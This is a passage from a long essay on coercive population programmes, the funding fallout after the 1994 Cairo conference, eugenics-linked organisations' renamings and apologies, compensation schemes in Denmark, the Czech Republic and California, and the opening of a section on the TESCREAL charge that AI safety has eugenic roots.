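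A change in the official aim did not protect patients in either country. In Peru, Fujimori's government adopted the language of women's rights and then increased sterilisations. India's government also adopted this language, while the states kept their targets under new names. Rules protected patients better when they changed what counted as success for nurses. Under Peru's rule of March 1998, every patient was supposed to receive counselling before leaving hospital, so staff had no reason to press a woman who refused. Under India's policy after 1996, staff were supposed to begin with what families wanted, but their managers still judged them by the number of operations.

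Complaints achieved most when they went to someone outside the health service. Peru's Ombudsman could obtain medical files and internal memoranda, published their contents, and got the ministry to issue new rules within weeks. In India, the committees that checked quality were part of the health service itself. In Madhya Pradesh, for instance, each district's chief medical officer headed its committee. Two days after the 2016 ruling, NAMHHR (2016), an alliance of Indian organisations working on maternal health, called for an independent commission to review the government's own audits, and for members of parliament, women's organisations and academics to oversee the programme. The quality committees cannot do that job, because a district officer who has missed his target for operations is badly placed to report that his staff put too much pressure on people to have them.

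CLADEM, journalists and the Ombudsman uncovered the abuses in Peru, and Biswas and Healthwatch Forum uncovered those in India. Neither government had exposed them itself. DEMUS, a feminist legal organisation in Lima, took Ramos's case to the inter-American system in 2010 and was still pursuing it fifteen years later. Some of these groups came from the movement that had won the new language at Cairo, and they could hold a government to promises it had made in public. This is the best evidence in either country that the reframing had practical value, but that value depended on organisations being willing and free to criticise a programme they had wanted.

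In Peru that freedom is now less secure. A law that took effect in April 2025 makes it a very serious offence for an organisation to use foreign aid to advise, assist or finance legal action against the state. DEMUS was then weeks away from the hearing in the Ramos case. The Inter-American Court ordered Peru not to punish DEMUS for representing Ramos's family, and repeated the order in its judgment.

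## What the new argument cost in money and political support

Many of the groups that held governments to their Cairo promises, and many of the clinics they watched, relied on foreign donors. Some veterans of family planning think the Cairo delegates put this money at risk. They complain that Cairo changed too much, the opposite of the feminist criticism that it changed too little.

They argue that fear of population growth led rich countries to pay for contraception abroad. In their account, feminists and their allies at Cairo made that fear disreputable and offered women's health and rights as the new reason to give. Donors found this reason less compelling and spent less on family planning, so women who wanted contraception went without. If all of this is true, the reform led to unwanted pregnancies among some of the poor women it was meant to protect.

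### Fear as a reason to give

Fear of population growth did bring in money. In *Explicating donor trends for population assistance*, Schindlmayr traces most of the long-term changes in population aid to four factors, including the influence of "alarmists and doomsayers" on public debate and the link between population aid and foreign aid in general. Because of that link, budgets could also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to birth rates.

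American policy does not fit this account neatly. At Mexico City in 1984, US delegates argued that population growth had, on balance, a neutral effect on economic development. The largest donor had therefore officially given up the fear of population growth ten years before Cairo, but population aid kept growing. According to the United Nations' *Flow of financial resources in international assistance for population* (1996), it rose from $972 million in 1990 to $1,310 million in 1993. World Bank loans, which vary widely from year to year, account for part of the increase, but aid rose by about a fifth even without them. Officials may have kept worrying about population growth despite what their delegates had said, or they may have had other reasons to pay.

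Some donors also promised more money as the language of reproductive health was being adopted. Just before the conference, Japan announced $3 billion over seven years for population and AIDS, and Germany planned to spend about $2.1 billion on population programmes between 1995 and 2000. Negotiators in New York had already shifted the draft programme towards reproductive health, so the change is very unlikely to have surprised either government.

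### The silence on population

Martha Campbell, a colleague of Malcolm Potts at Berkeley, asked in the title of a 2007 article why there was such silence on population. She held the women's advocates at Cairo partly responsible, along with falling birth rates, AIDS and religious conservatism. Gillespie, who had run USAID's population office, makes a similar complaint in *Whatever Happened to Family Planning And, for That Matter, Reproductive Health*. He concedes that critics at Cairo were attacking badly designed programmes, not contraception, but thinks many people came away believing "that we needed to provide less family planning".

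Brown and Hardee (2024), in *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action … Normalize the Discourse on Population?*, agree about the silence on population growth but do not blame the Cairo text, which has a chapter on population growth and structure. They describe a Kenyan who ran a foundation's population programme and told a 2009 forum that ignoring population growth endangered the Cairo goals. She said women and girls suffer first when schools and health services are overwhelmed, and audience members heckled her. In 2021 Malawi's environment minister asked a UN climate conference to put gender and population growth at the centre of its work, but the rest of the meeting barely covered population.

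Ministries in poor countries were more open about wanting to lower fertility. Brown and Hardee cite a review of 15 national and regional population policies written in Africa and Asia after Cairo, all of which had that aim. The silence was mainly among international organisations and donors. *The International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) at 30* (Speidel and O'Sullivan, 2024) quotes UNFPA's 2023 report on world population: "human reproduction is neither the problem nor the solution". This is a large change for an agency that began as a trust fund for population activities.

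People who enforce the taboo have a reason, since the officials who pressured patients often thought population growth was an emergency. But shouting down a Kenyan who is describing her own country's schools does not protect patients.

### What donors paid

Cairo was the first UN conference to put a price on its own recommendations. In the programme's chapter *Resource mobilization and allocation*, delegates estimated that poorer countries would need $17.0 billion in 2000 and $18.5 billion in 2005, with donors paying about a third. Donors gave $2.6 billion in 2000, about 46 per cent of their share, according to UNFPA. For 2003, El Feki gives a figure of $2.3 billion, UNFPA (2004) gives a total of $3.1 billion, and PAI's *Are nations meeting commitments to fund reproductive health* counts $4.7 billion from all sources. Even the highest figure is well below the $6.1 billion due from donors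 by 2005.

Population aid rose to $10.4 billion by 2008, according to the United Nations' *Flow of financial resources for assisting in the implementation of the Programme* (2011). This slightly exceeded the inflation-adjusted value of the $6.8 billion that the Cairo delegates had asked donors to provide by 2010. But most of the increase went to HIV, and family planning was no longer the largest item.

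| Purpose | Share of Cairo cost estimate for 2005 | Share of population aid, 1995 | Share of population aid, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 62% | 55% | 13% |
| Other reproductive health | 29% | 18% | 25% |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 8% | 9% | 47% |
| Research and data | 1% | 18% | 15% |

The first column follows from the delegates' estimates, and the shares of aid come from UN figures that PRB (2005) reproduced. UNFPA began recording this breakdown only in 1995, so these figures cannot show how family planning's share changed at Cairo. From 1999 it also counted AIDS treatment, which the Cairo estimates had left out. Family planning's share can also fall while its funding rises, if the total budget grows faster.

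Donor aid for family planning fell by roughly half after 1995, before adjusting for inflation. Donors committed $723 million in 1995 and more than $600 million in all but one year up to 1999, but only about $338 million in 2007, according to figures from the news service IRIN, relayed by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Speidel and O'Sullivan give a low point of $404 million. The Cairo estimates implied that donors should be giving $3.8 billion by 2005.

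The critics are right that funding fell, but the timing weakens their case that the Cairo reframing caused it. Aid budgets take a year or two to change, but the steepest fall came at least five years after the conference, long enough for other causes to have contributed.

The recovery in funding also counts against them. Donors gave more after FP2020 began in 2012, and by 2019 they were spending $1.52 billion a year on family planning. If that figure and the 1995 figure count the same things, spending was higher than in 1995 even after inflation. FP2020 publicly argued for women's health and access to contraception, so donors were willing to fund family planning on something close to the Cairo argument once it came with a simple target of 120 million additional users.

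### Why family planning lost its place

For *Dilemma of Past Success* (2005), Ann Blanc and Amy Tsui interviewed 27 programme managers, researchers and senior staff of donors and other organisations, and held discussions with 12 younger professionals. They told PRB that participants broadly agreed on four reasons for family planning's loss of visibility: less alarm about population growth, competition from other causes, rising political conservatism and weak leadership. Many also blamed Cairo for making the message diffuse. "When reproductive health becomes too big, family planning gets lost," one said. Most of those interviewed had worked in the field for at least twenty years, but they did not include the legislators who voted on aid budgets.

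Reduced alarm about population growth is a serious alternative to the Cairo conference as an explanation for the loss of funding. By the early 2000s, Gillespie notes, birth rates had fallen so far that some commentators thought family planning programmes had finished their work. The conference's critics argue that donors gave money because they feared population growth. If so, slower growth would have reduced funding even without the conference, which makes it harder to blame Cairo.

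AIDS explains the change in shares better than it explains the fall in dollars. About 20 million people had HIV at the time of the conference and 38 million ten years later, according to El Feki. The US government alone promised $15 billion over five years to fight the disease. Much of this was new money that family planning would never have received. But AIDS drew staff and political attention away from family planning, and Blanc and Tsui heard that young people who might once have joined the field were choosing AIDS work instead.

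Family planning and AIDS programmes need not have competed. Gillespie cites a testing and counselling programme for women with HIV in which the yearly pregnancy rate fell from 22 to 9 per cent once staff offered family planning, but few programmes for preventing transmission from mother to child offered it. The demographer John Cleland and his colleagues treated the two causes as competing priorities. In *Family planning: the unfinished agenda* (2006), they write that funding and promotion of family planning had waned for a decade. A press release from Cleland's university, LSHTM's *Call for Europe to take the lead in revitalising family planning agenda* (2006), presents population growth as a bigger threat to the Millennium Development Goals than AIDS.

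In November 1994, less than two months after Cairo, Republicans won control of Congress. In the 1996 budget they cut population aid by about a third and made USAID release it in monthly instalments. Many Republicans opposed abortion or disliked foreign aid in general, and they would probably have cut this money whatever delegates had agreed in Cairo. But Gillespie warns against putting most of the blame on Washington. In 2001 the United States still supplied 53 per cent of donor money for reproductive health. It spent 8 per cent of its aid on reproductive health, compared with an average of 3 per cent for all donors. Several governments that praised the Cairo programme paid little towards it.

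Cairo probably had more to do with the omission of reproductive health from the Millennium Development Goals in 2000. El Feki attributes the omission largely to political nervousness, and the new vocabulary was one source of that nervousness. The Guttmacher Institute (2014) reports that conservative governments resisted the terms "reproductive health" and "reproductive rights" because they saw both as code for abortion rights. A goal of supplying contraception to women who asked for it might have met less opposition. The UN later added a reproductive health target, but by then donors had spent several years planning around a list without one.

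The breadth of the Cairo programme also made it difficult and expensive to carry out. Gillespie calls it "visionary, but not actionable". When donors added treatment of sexually transmitted infections to family planning clinics, as the programme encouraged, they greatly underestimated the difficulty and the expense. USAID, an early supporter, later described the results as "unimpressive and sometimes even deleterious". Speidel and O'Sullivan think the delegates' estimate of the cost of reproductive health care was also far too low, because hardly anyone had data on it.

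Some feminists wanted to move money away from contraception. Potts quotes Joan Dunlop, who had helped write Rockefeller's Bucharest speech, saying that her allies knew of "huge streams of money going into contraceptive development" and wanted to redirect them. He replies that this funding never exceeded $15 million a year. The Cairo delegates, however, assigned family planning $10.2 billion of the $17.0 billion they thought necessary for 2000, so donors who cut it were departing from the Cairo programme.

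Cairo replaced an argument for family planning that was already losing force with one that was harder to explain to a finance minister. The change probably reduced funding somewhat, but AIDS, falling birth rates and the new Congress together seem enough to explain most of the decline.

### Who went without

After Cairo, the share of married or cohabiting women worldwide who used any contraceptive method rose from 58 per cent in 1994 to 64 per cent in 2012, according to the Guttmacher Institute, and unmet need for contraception fell slightly. Poorer countries were paying for most of the services. UNFPA estimated their spending in 2003 at $11.7 billion, close to the two-thirds of the total cost that delegates at Cairo had expected them to pay by 2005.

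Much of that came from a few large countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico. A woman in São Paulo would hardly have noticed a cut in US funding, but clinics in countries where donors paid for most of the contraceptives might have run out. Gillespie cites surveys from 44 countries in which 18 per cent of the poorest fifth of women used modern contraception, compared with 36 per cent of the richest fifth. The poorest women would have found it hardest to buy their own contraceptives when free supplies ran out.

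Potts points to Kenya, where fertility stopped falling, and to Niger, where women still had 7.6 children on average although infant mortality had halved since 1990. Niger is a poor example because women there have told surveyors they want about nine children, so more contraceptives would have helped some of them but not changed the average much. Kenya is a better example, since many women there already wanted smaller families. Even so, researchers would need to know which clinics lost supplies, and when, to say how many women went without contraceptives because of the cuts.

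### UNFPA and China

The new argument did not make family planning harder to attack in the United States. Supporters of the Cairo language could have accepted some loss of money if it had.

President Clinton had restored American funding for UNFPA in 1993, but from 2002 President George W. Bush used the 1985 rule against coercive programmes to withhold $34 million a year. A State Department team had visited China and, like other delegations, found no evidence that UNFPA supported coercion there. The administration argued that any help UNFPA gave Chinese family planning agencies let them carry out a coercive policy more efficiently.

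UNFPA's defenders say that it was changing China's birth-limit policy from inside. The Center for Global Development's *China Case Study* credits UNFPA with encouraging services based on quality and with giving Chinese officials a way to discuss birth limits frankly. In 1998 UNFPA began a project in 32 counties on condition that they dropped their birth quotas, but it still worked there alongside officials who fined couples for unauthorised children.

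UNFPA's opponents had some reason for suspicion. In 1983 the UN gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister responsible for that year's sterilisation campaign in China. A member of Congress who remembered this might want more proof of reform than a new vocabulary. But sceptics should also have considered the State Department team's 2002 findings. The ban nevertheless stayed in place until 2009.

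### The Mexico City Policy

In 1984, ten years before the Cairo conference, the United States adopted a rule denying money to foreign groups that perform or promote abortion. Every Republican president since then has applied the rule, and every Democratic president has withdrawn it. El Feki reports that after Bush restored it in 2001, IPPF and Marie Stopes International cut back clinics in Kenya, Ghana and elsewhere that had also provided contraception and basic care.

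Other governments promised to help, and Britain raised its support for IPPF by a third in 2004. But *Filling the "decency gap"*, a study of how donors respond to the policy, finds that they generally did not make up for its effects in the countries that lost money.

The Cairo language did little to calm this dispute because both sides could quote it. Supporters of legal abortion cite the right to decide freely about having children, while opponents cite the rule that nobody should promote abortion as a method of family planning. C-Fam's *What is the "unfinished business" of the ICPD* describes the conference as the place where governments blocked a right to abortion. The old language had not prevented the dispute either, since President Reagan introduced the policy when population growth was still the field's main argument.

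### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress had been providing about $600 million a year for family planning abroad when President Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025. He restored the Mexico City Policy four days later. By March his administration had cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, including nearly all of its family planning work, and in July it closed the agency. It also decided to destroy contraceptives worth $9.7 million stored in a Belgian warehouse, although other organisations had offered to distribute them.

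UNFPA lost existing grants worth more than $300 million. In May 2025 the Trump administration invoked the 1985 rule again to bar future funding, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from UNFPA. That month his administration also extended the Mexico City Policy to nearly all non-military foreign aid and added restrictions on work concerning gender identity and diversity. Its budget request for 2026 had included no money for family planning abroad.

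A better slogan would probably not have saved the family planning programmes. The administration also cut food aid and programmes for many diseases, which nobody had accused of population control. But it cut family planning more deeply than HIV treatment, which kept part of its funding. Britain and Germany were reducing their aid budgets at the same time, so they were less able to help than in 2004.

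### When governments want more births

Between 2015 and 2019, 69 governments had policies to lower fertility and 55 had policies to raise it, according to UN figures that Brown and Hardee cite. The Cairo bargain suited governments that wanted fewer births, because they had their own reason to supply clinics with contraceptives, but governments that want more births have a reason not to.

Policies to raise the birth rate can respect the Cairo principle. In 2020 Hungary exempted mothers of four or more children from income tax for life. A woman who stops at two loses nothing, so by Wertheimer's test the exemption is an offer. It may also help couples who want another child and cannot afford one, as a good clinic helps women who want no more. But the exemption is worth most to mothers with high earnings and almost nothing to those without jobs. Osborn wanted larger families among the people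 he judged most capable, and the exemption raises the question of whose births it is meant to encourage.

Iran, whose earlier voluntary programme Potts admires, went much further in 2021, when it passed a law that ended free contraceptives in the public health service and banned most sterilisations there. Women can still buy pills at a pharmacy, but those who can't afford them may have to go without. China, which punished extra births for decades, took a much milder step in the same direction by charging value-added tax on contraceptives from January 2026.

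Iran's actions go against paragraph 7.2 of the Cairo text, which gives people a right to affordable family planning methods of their choice, but no one can enforce that paragraph against Iran. The text's most practical rule, a ban on quotas for recruiting clients, is less useful here because a government that wants more births can stop supplying the clinics. Brown and Hardee hope that people will use human rights standards and national commissions to hold such governments to account, which requires commissions that are free to criticise the government.

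Bringing back the fear of population growth, as some critics want, would make the case for contraception depend on the birth rate. If a woman in Tehran is given contraception because there are too many births, that reason disappears when her government decides there are too few. Her right to decide how many children to have applies in both cases.

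## Renaming, apology and compensation

An organisation with a stigmatised past can rename itself, disavow its founders, apologise for particular acts, or pay the people it harmed. Governments can also prosecute. The easier responses are weak evidence of reform, because an organisation can make them without changing its practices.

Renaming an institution involves legal fees, new signs and some lost recognition among donors, and shows only that the old name had become a burden. Disavowing a founder offends her admirers and gives opponents a statement to quote. It shows what the present leaders are willing to say about a founder, who has usually died by then. An apology for specific acts is more demanding because it puts facts on record that researchers can check and claimants can cite in court. An institution that pays compensation must decide what counted as a wrong and who suffered it. Prosecution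 goes furthest because it tests evidence against named people who may go to prison. It is rare, and Peru's prosecutors closed one of the largest attempts in October 2026.

### From the Sterilization League to EngenderHealth

EngenderHealth, an American organisation that supports reproductive health services in Africa and Asia, has had at least eight names.

| From | Name | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Sterilization League of New Jersey | Lobbied for a state law to sterilise people it judged unfit, whether or not they agreed |
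| 1943 | Birthright | Took the campaign to other states |
| 1950 | Human Betterment Association of America | Moved gradually towards voluntary operations |
| 1962 | Human Betterment Association for Voluntary Sterilization | Promoted voluntary operations to doctors and the public |
| 1965 | Association for Voluntary Sterilization | Also presented sterilisation as a check on population growth; from 1972 supported services abroad with USAID money |
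| 1984 | Association for Voluntary Surgical Contraception | Supported the same operations, with more training in counselling and consent |
| 1994 | AVSC International | Added other contraceptives, maternal care and treatment after unsafe abortion |
| 2001 | EngenderHealth | Continued this wider work and later took on the repair of childbirth injuries |

The League changed its name and its work at different times. Its founder, Marian Olden, wanted compulsory sterilization laws, and her colleagues forced her out in 1948, partly because her abrasive campaigning was losing them support. The change from compulsory to voluntary sterilization, which mattered most to patients, came mainly under the name "Human Betterment", which sounds more eugenic today than "Birthright".

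In 1971 the association joined civil liberties lawyers in suing hospitals that refused to sterilise women who asked for it. Many hospitals had sterilised a woman only if her age multiplied by her number of children was at least 120, so a woman of 30 needed four children. The lawsuits gave American women more choice, although Hugh Moore, who had recently led the association, valued sterilisation mainly as a way to slow population growth.

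The 1984 name dropped the word "sterilization", but the surgery stayed the same. At the time, the association's partner in Bangladesh was working in the national programme that paid clients. A reader who relied on the word "voluntary" in the name would have missed these payments. The 1994 and 2001 names followed a real expansion of services, though staff offering a wider range of services can still treat a woman badly when she refuses a method.

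Other renamings were less informative. In the early 1970s the American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology, and said the new name did not coincide with any change in its interests or policies. The British Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute in 1989, after Francis Galton, who had coined the word "eugenics", and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021. Neither change marked the end of its campaigning, because it was already mainly a learned society for genetics.

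Biologists and activists founded Zero Population Growth in 1968, and the group changed its name to Population Connection in 2002. It still pursues the goal in its old name, ending population growth, by promoting voluntary family planning and education. The Eugenics Archive, an online history, describes the group as typical of the environmental movement's long association with population control.

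Marie Stopes International renamed itself MSI Reproductive Choices in November 2020, citing Stopes's support for eugenics. Stopes had never worked for the organisation, whose founders took over her former London clinic in 1976, eighteen years after her death, and used her name because it was famous. The organisation lost some recognition by dropping the name, but it had no programme of hers to abandon.

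### Margaret Sanger's name

In July 2020 Planned Parenthood of Greater New York, a branch of the largest American provider of abortion, announced it would remove Sanger's name from its Manhattan clinic. The chair of its board, Karen Seltzer, said the step acknowledged Planned Parenthood's contributions to "historical reproductive harm within communities of color". A month earlier, several hundred current and former employees had signed a letter accusing the branch's management of racism and complaining about the pay and promotion of Black staff. Removing the name addressed one of their grievances but not their complaint about pay.

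Seltzer conceded that the organisation itself had done harm, but she named no programme or patients. In April 2021 Planned Parenthood's national president, Alexis McGill Johnson, was more specific in an essay for the *New York Times*. She described Sanger's talk to a women's auxiliary of the Ku Klux Klan, her support for the Supreme Court's 1927 decision allowing compulsory sterilisation, and her backing for trials of the contraceptive pill in Puerto Rico, where researchers did not tell women that the drug was experimental. Readers can check each of these, but none gives a patient a claim against Planned Parenthood. Since most concern Sanger's opinions and alliances, it is unclear what compensation would be for.

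Some supporters of abortion rights thought the disavowal was a mistake. The columnist Katha Pollitt argued that it could only help abortion opponents. Sanger had also gone to jail for opening the first American birth control clinic, in a poor immigrant district of Brooklyn. A board has to either keep her name on a building or remove it, although her record includes both this and her remarks on sterilisation.

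Neither the Population Council nor Pathfinder International has made a disavowal as prominent as Planned Parenthood's. Pathfinder's founder, Clarence Gamble, an heir to the Procter & Gamble fortune, paid for some of Birthright's field work and helped to found a league that promoted sterilisation in North Carolina. Researchers can read the Population Council's papers at the Rockefeller Archive Center, including the draft charter with its eugenic clause. Opening these papers was more useful than criticising Frederick Osborn, because it lets outsiders decide what the Council has to answer for.

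### Denmark's payments to Greenlandic women

ICTJ's *Denmark and Greenland Apologize for Painful Legacy of Forced Inuit Contraception* (2025) reports that the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland, Mette Frederiksen and Jens-Frederik Nielsen, apologised on 27 August 2025. At a ceremony in Nuuk the next month, Frederiksen apologised for an injustice that women had suffered because they were Greenlanders. Her wording admitted discrimination, which a vaguer statement of regret for past practices would have avoided. The contraception campaign was also population policy. B.T.'s *Regeringen åbner alligevel for klageadgang i spiralsag* (2026) reports that the historical inquiry found officials had expected slower population growth to ease pressure on housing, schools and social spending.

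On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament voted by 100 to 10 to pay each eligible woman 300,000 kroner, a little over €40,000, according to ABC Color's *Parlamento danés aprueba una compensación a groenlandesas por anticonceptivos implantados* (2026). The government's June bill, Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om godtgørelsesordning for kvinder omfattet af antikonceptionssagen (spiralsagen)* (2026), sets three conditions. A woman must have lived in Greenland at some time before 1992. She must declare on her honour that she received contraception without consent, in Greenland or Denmark, between 1960 and 1991. She must also show that this is probable, and a credible account can be enough. A knowingly false declaration can bring up to two years in prison.

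The bill's explanatory notes define lack of consent broadly, covering girls who did not dare to object, women who did not understand what a doctor was doing, and women who had not been properly told about the consequences. The scheme covers implants and contraceptive injections as well as IUDs. It also helps women who might have had no case in court, because Danish claims for damages normally expire after at most ten years, except for some claims by people who were children at the time.

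The Danish government expected to spend 1.6 billion kroner on compensation by 2029, enough for about 5,300 women. PBS's *Denmark to compensate thousands of Indigenous women and girls in Greenland* (2025) gives an estimate of 4,500 who could be entitled to it. *De første fire kvinder er blevet tildelt godtgørelse i spiralsagen* (Veirum, 2026) reports that 353 women had applied by 4 September, three days after the law came into force, and that four had already been awarded compensation.

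Most of the dispute concerns what the law leaves out. If a woman dies after applying, her heirs take over her claim, but they cannot apply on behalf of a woman who died before applying. A woman who was 30 when a doctor fitted her IUD in 1966 would have been 90 when parliament voted.

Every woman receives 300,000 kroner, whether she could never have children afterwards or had her IUD taken out after a few months. The injuries listed in a wire story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd (2026), an American radio station, include serious infections, scarred fallopian tubes and removal of the uterus. If a woman sues for more, the payment will count towards any award. But the flat rate spares women from proving, perhaps with records from the 1960s, that the device caused a particular injury.

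The Danish law also excludes contraception given after 1991, because Greenland took over its own health service in January 1992. Greenland's government set aside 4.5 million kroner for those later cases, enough for 15 women. Twenty applied in the first week and a half, according to High North News' *20 Women Have Applied for Compensation for the ‘Coil Campaign’*. Women claiming from Greenland had eleven weeks to apply, from October to December 2025, while those claiming from Denmark have more than two years.

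A group of 143 women are suing Denmark for violating their human rights and want 43 million kroner, about 300,000 each. The bill lets the health ministry settle with them for that sum. If they accept, they will get the money without waiting for a trial, which ABC Color says is likely in 2027, but they will probably lose the chance of a court ruling on whether the state violated their rights.

Jonas Christoffersen, who co-wrote one of the two expert reports on human rights in the case, urged parliament to wait for those reports, which were due the day after the vote. Parliament had no majority for a delay, but the health minister, Ida Auken, backed amendments to let rejected applicants go to an appeals board instead of straight to court and to allow some late applications for up to a year.

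Naaja Nathanielsen, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, called the law a very concrete recognition of the trauma, while the other, Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, called it the least Denmark could do and the case "the tip of the iceberg". According to Rigsombudsmanden i Grønland's *Institut for Menneskerettigheders årsberetning til Inatsisartut* (2026), the Danish Institute for Human Rights wants a fund for everyone who suffered systematic violations because they were Inuit or Greenlandic. UN human rights experts also asked for action on forced adoptions and the removal of Inuit children from their families, and wanted the women to take part in designing the remedies, according to AgenSIR's *Groenlandia* (2026).

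Veronika Fikfak, writing for EJIL: Talk!, argues that individual payments should come with collective remedies agreed with the Greenlandic community, because the Inuit were also harmed as a people. Nielsen plans a reconciliation commission that he says should uncover the truth without assigning blame. Retired doctors and officials may speak more freely if they don't expect to be blamed. But a woman who was fitted with an IUD at 13, and who wants to know who made the decision and whether that person will be held accountable, may learn who it was without seeing them held accountable.

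### The Czech Republic and California

The Czech Republic pays 300,000 crowns, about €12,000. Metro.cz reports that the scheme covers women whom doctors sterilised between 1 July 1966 and 31 March 2012 without a free and informed decision. In 2004 the European Roma Rights Centre raised suspicions that hospitals were forcing sterilisation mainly on Roma women. The size of the payments is a poor measure of the harm, because a sterilised Czech woman receives less than a third of what Denmark pays a woman in compensation for an IUD, which can usually be removed.

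The two countries may also differ in how readily they believe claimants. One Czech woman, sterilised at a hospital in Žatec in 2001, says she knowingly signed only a consent to anaesthesia. The health ministry rejected her claim and then refused to consider a second one. The Supreme Administrative Court has ruled that the ministry must examine a repeat application if it contains new facts or legal arguments. Her lawyers call the ruling a breakthrough for other women whose claims were rejected, while the ministry calls it a procedural correction. Women who want to reapply have until 2 January 2027.

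The journalist Law reports in *A New Booklet Seeks to End Reproductive Injustices Behind Bars* that doctors sterilised more than 850 people in California women's prisons between 2005 and 2013, many of whom did not know beforehand that they would be unable to have children. In 2021 the state agreed to pay $4.5 million to nearly 800 people who had undergone procedures that could have sterilised them. It also accepted claims from survivors of its old eugenics law, repealed in 1979, under which state institutions had sterilised about 20,000 people.

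Shared equally among 800 people, the money would have come to about $5,600 each, but the state divided it among the claimants it approved, who were far fewer. It refused Ezekiel Teaque's claim and paid him only after he appealed. A prison gynaecologist had recommended removing one of his ovaries because of a cyst, and seven years later a surgeon told him that the other was already missing. The programme closed in 2025, so prisoners who learn later that they were sterilised can no longer use it.

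### Who paid

Taxpayers paid the compensation in all three places, and the doctors had worked in public hospitals, prisons or health services. No foundation or population organisation contributed. No foreign donor is known to have compensated people sterilised in India, Bangladesh or Peru, although the Eugenics Archive lists international aid organisations among the supporters of Peru's programme.

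There is a legal reason for this. A patient normally has a claim against the surgeon's employer, and a donor can reply that it paid for a voluntary service and that local officials broke the rules. That defence is fair if the donor knew nothing about the pressure, but much weaker if it helped pay for the incentives, as USAID did in Bangladesh.

The organisations that promoted a policy may also have closed by the time anyone pays compensation. In 2013 North Carolina set aside $10 million for people sterilised under its eugenics programme. The league that Gamble helped to found there, which promoted the programme for decades, had closed in 1988.

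A foundation can still make a specific apology, with money, for its part in a programme that someone else ran. In 2022 the Milbank Memorial Fund, once the main funder of American demography, apologised for its role in the Tuskegee study, which was unrelated to birth control. In that study, government doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis. The Fund admitted that it had paid for the men's burials on condition that their families allowed autopsies, and it gave money to an organisation of the men's descendants.

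### Whether the critics were satisfied

In May 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to review a ruling against an Indiana ban on abortions sought because of a fetus's sex, race or disability. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the issue could wait, but wrote a long opinion arguing that states have a compelling interest in preventing abortion from becoming "a tool of modern-day eugenics". He traced legal abortion to a birth control movement that developed alongside eugenics. He acknowledged that Margaret Sanger had distinguished contraception from abortion, but thought her eugenic arguments applied even more strongly to abortion.

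Adam Cohen, whose history of American sterilisation law Thomas had cited, objected that eugenic sterilisation and abortion differ in who decides and why. A state board that sterilises a woman to improve the population overrides her, whereas a woman who ends a pregnancy is deciding about her own life. This distinction answers most of Thomas's opinion, but it answers the point about disability less fully. A doctor who presses a couple to end a pregnancy after a prenatal test is selecting births by quality, even if the couple makes the final decision.

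Planned Parenthood's disavowals in 2020 and 2021 did not end the accusations of eugenics. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, the majority cited Thomas's opinion in a footnote on the motives of some supporters of abortion, but said it was not questioning anyone's motives. The Capital Research Center published its account of eugenics evolving into population control the same year. These critics object to abortion, and in some cases to contraception, so they would still have objected if Sanger had never discussed heredity.

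Feminist critics were not satisfied either, but for a different reason. In 2025, after most of the renamings, Senderowicz and Nandagiri objected to the aims of programmes and the way they measure success. Renaming MSI or taking a name off a building in Manhattan does not help a woman whose nurse refuses to remove her implant.

In disavowing Sanger, Planned Parenthood rightly confirmed that she supported eugenics. But the disavowal is almost no evidence about whether Planned Parenthood now tries to reduce the number of Black children, because by 2020 the organisation would have had good reason to issue it whether or not that charge was true.

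Evidence about current practice is more useful. The Guttmacher Institute reported in 2014 that fewer than one in ten American abortion clinics were in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which counts against the claim that providers choose sites to target Black women. The Institute began as part of Planned Parenthood, but others can check the clinics' addresses. However, evidence about location does not cover what staff advise patients.

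There is very little evidence on how renaming, apology or compensation affects patients. Researchers could compare Black women's trust in the Manhattan clinic in New York before and after July 2020, or study whether Greenlandic women who receive compensation become more willing to see a gynaecologist. Sur's findings on lasting distrust of government doctors in India suggest that an apology may take a long time to have an effect that surveys could detect.

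## AI safety and the charge of eugenic roots

Population organisations face questions about eugenicist founders, and since 2023 critics of the technology industry have made a similar charge against AI safety. This field tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction.

The fullest statement of the charge is a paper that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They wanted to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements and called the group TESCREAL, from the initials:

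- Transhumanism: people should use technology to live far longer, think better and eventually become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in its politics, which began in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism: machines will start to improve themselves and leave human intelligence behind.
- Cosmism, in its modern form: minds descended from ours should spread through space and remake it.
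- Rationalism: a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong that tries to reason better, and that took up the dangers of AI early.
- Effective altruism: a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money, guided by evidence and calculation.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

### The argument and its premises

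According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, on reporting about projects and money, and on histories of eugenics. Torres also knew many of the people, having been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
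2. Modern transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, with genetic engineering and AI in place of controlled breeding.
3. The other six movements share much of transhumanism's vision, and many of its members and donors.
4. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the leading AGI companies.
5. The old eugenicists' prejudices, including their habit of ranking people by intelligence, remain common in these circles.
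6. The race to build AGI therefore serves eugenic ideals, and it harms marginalised people now.

Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the companies building AGI. They discuss AI safety because these companies describe themselves as safety organisations, which Gebru and Torres think helps the companies escape blame for the harm their products already do. Many of those who warn of extinction also belong to the same movements as those building AGI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, describes the simpler complaint that elites worry about extinction because they expect to escape most other harms from AI.

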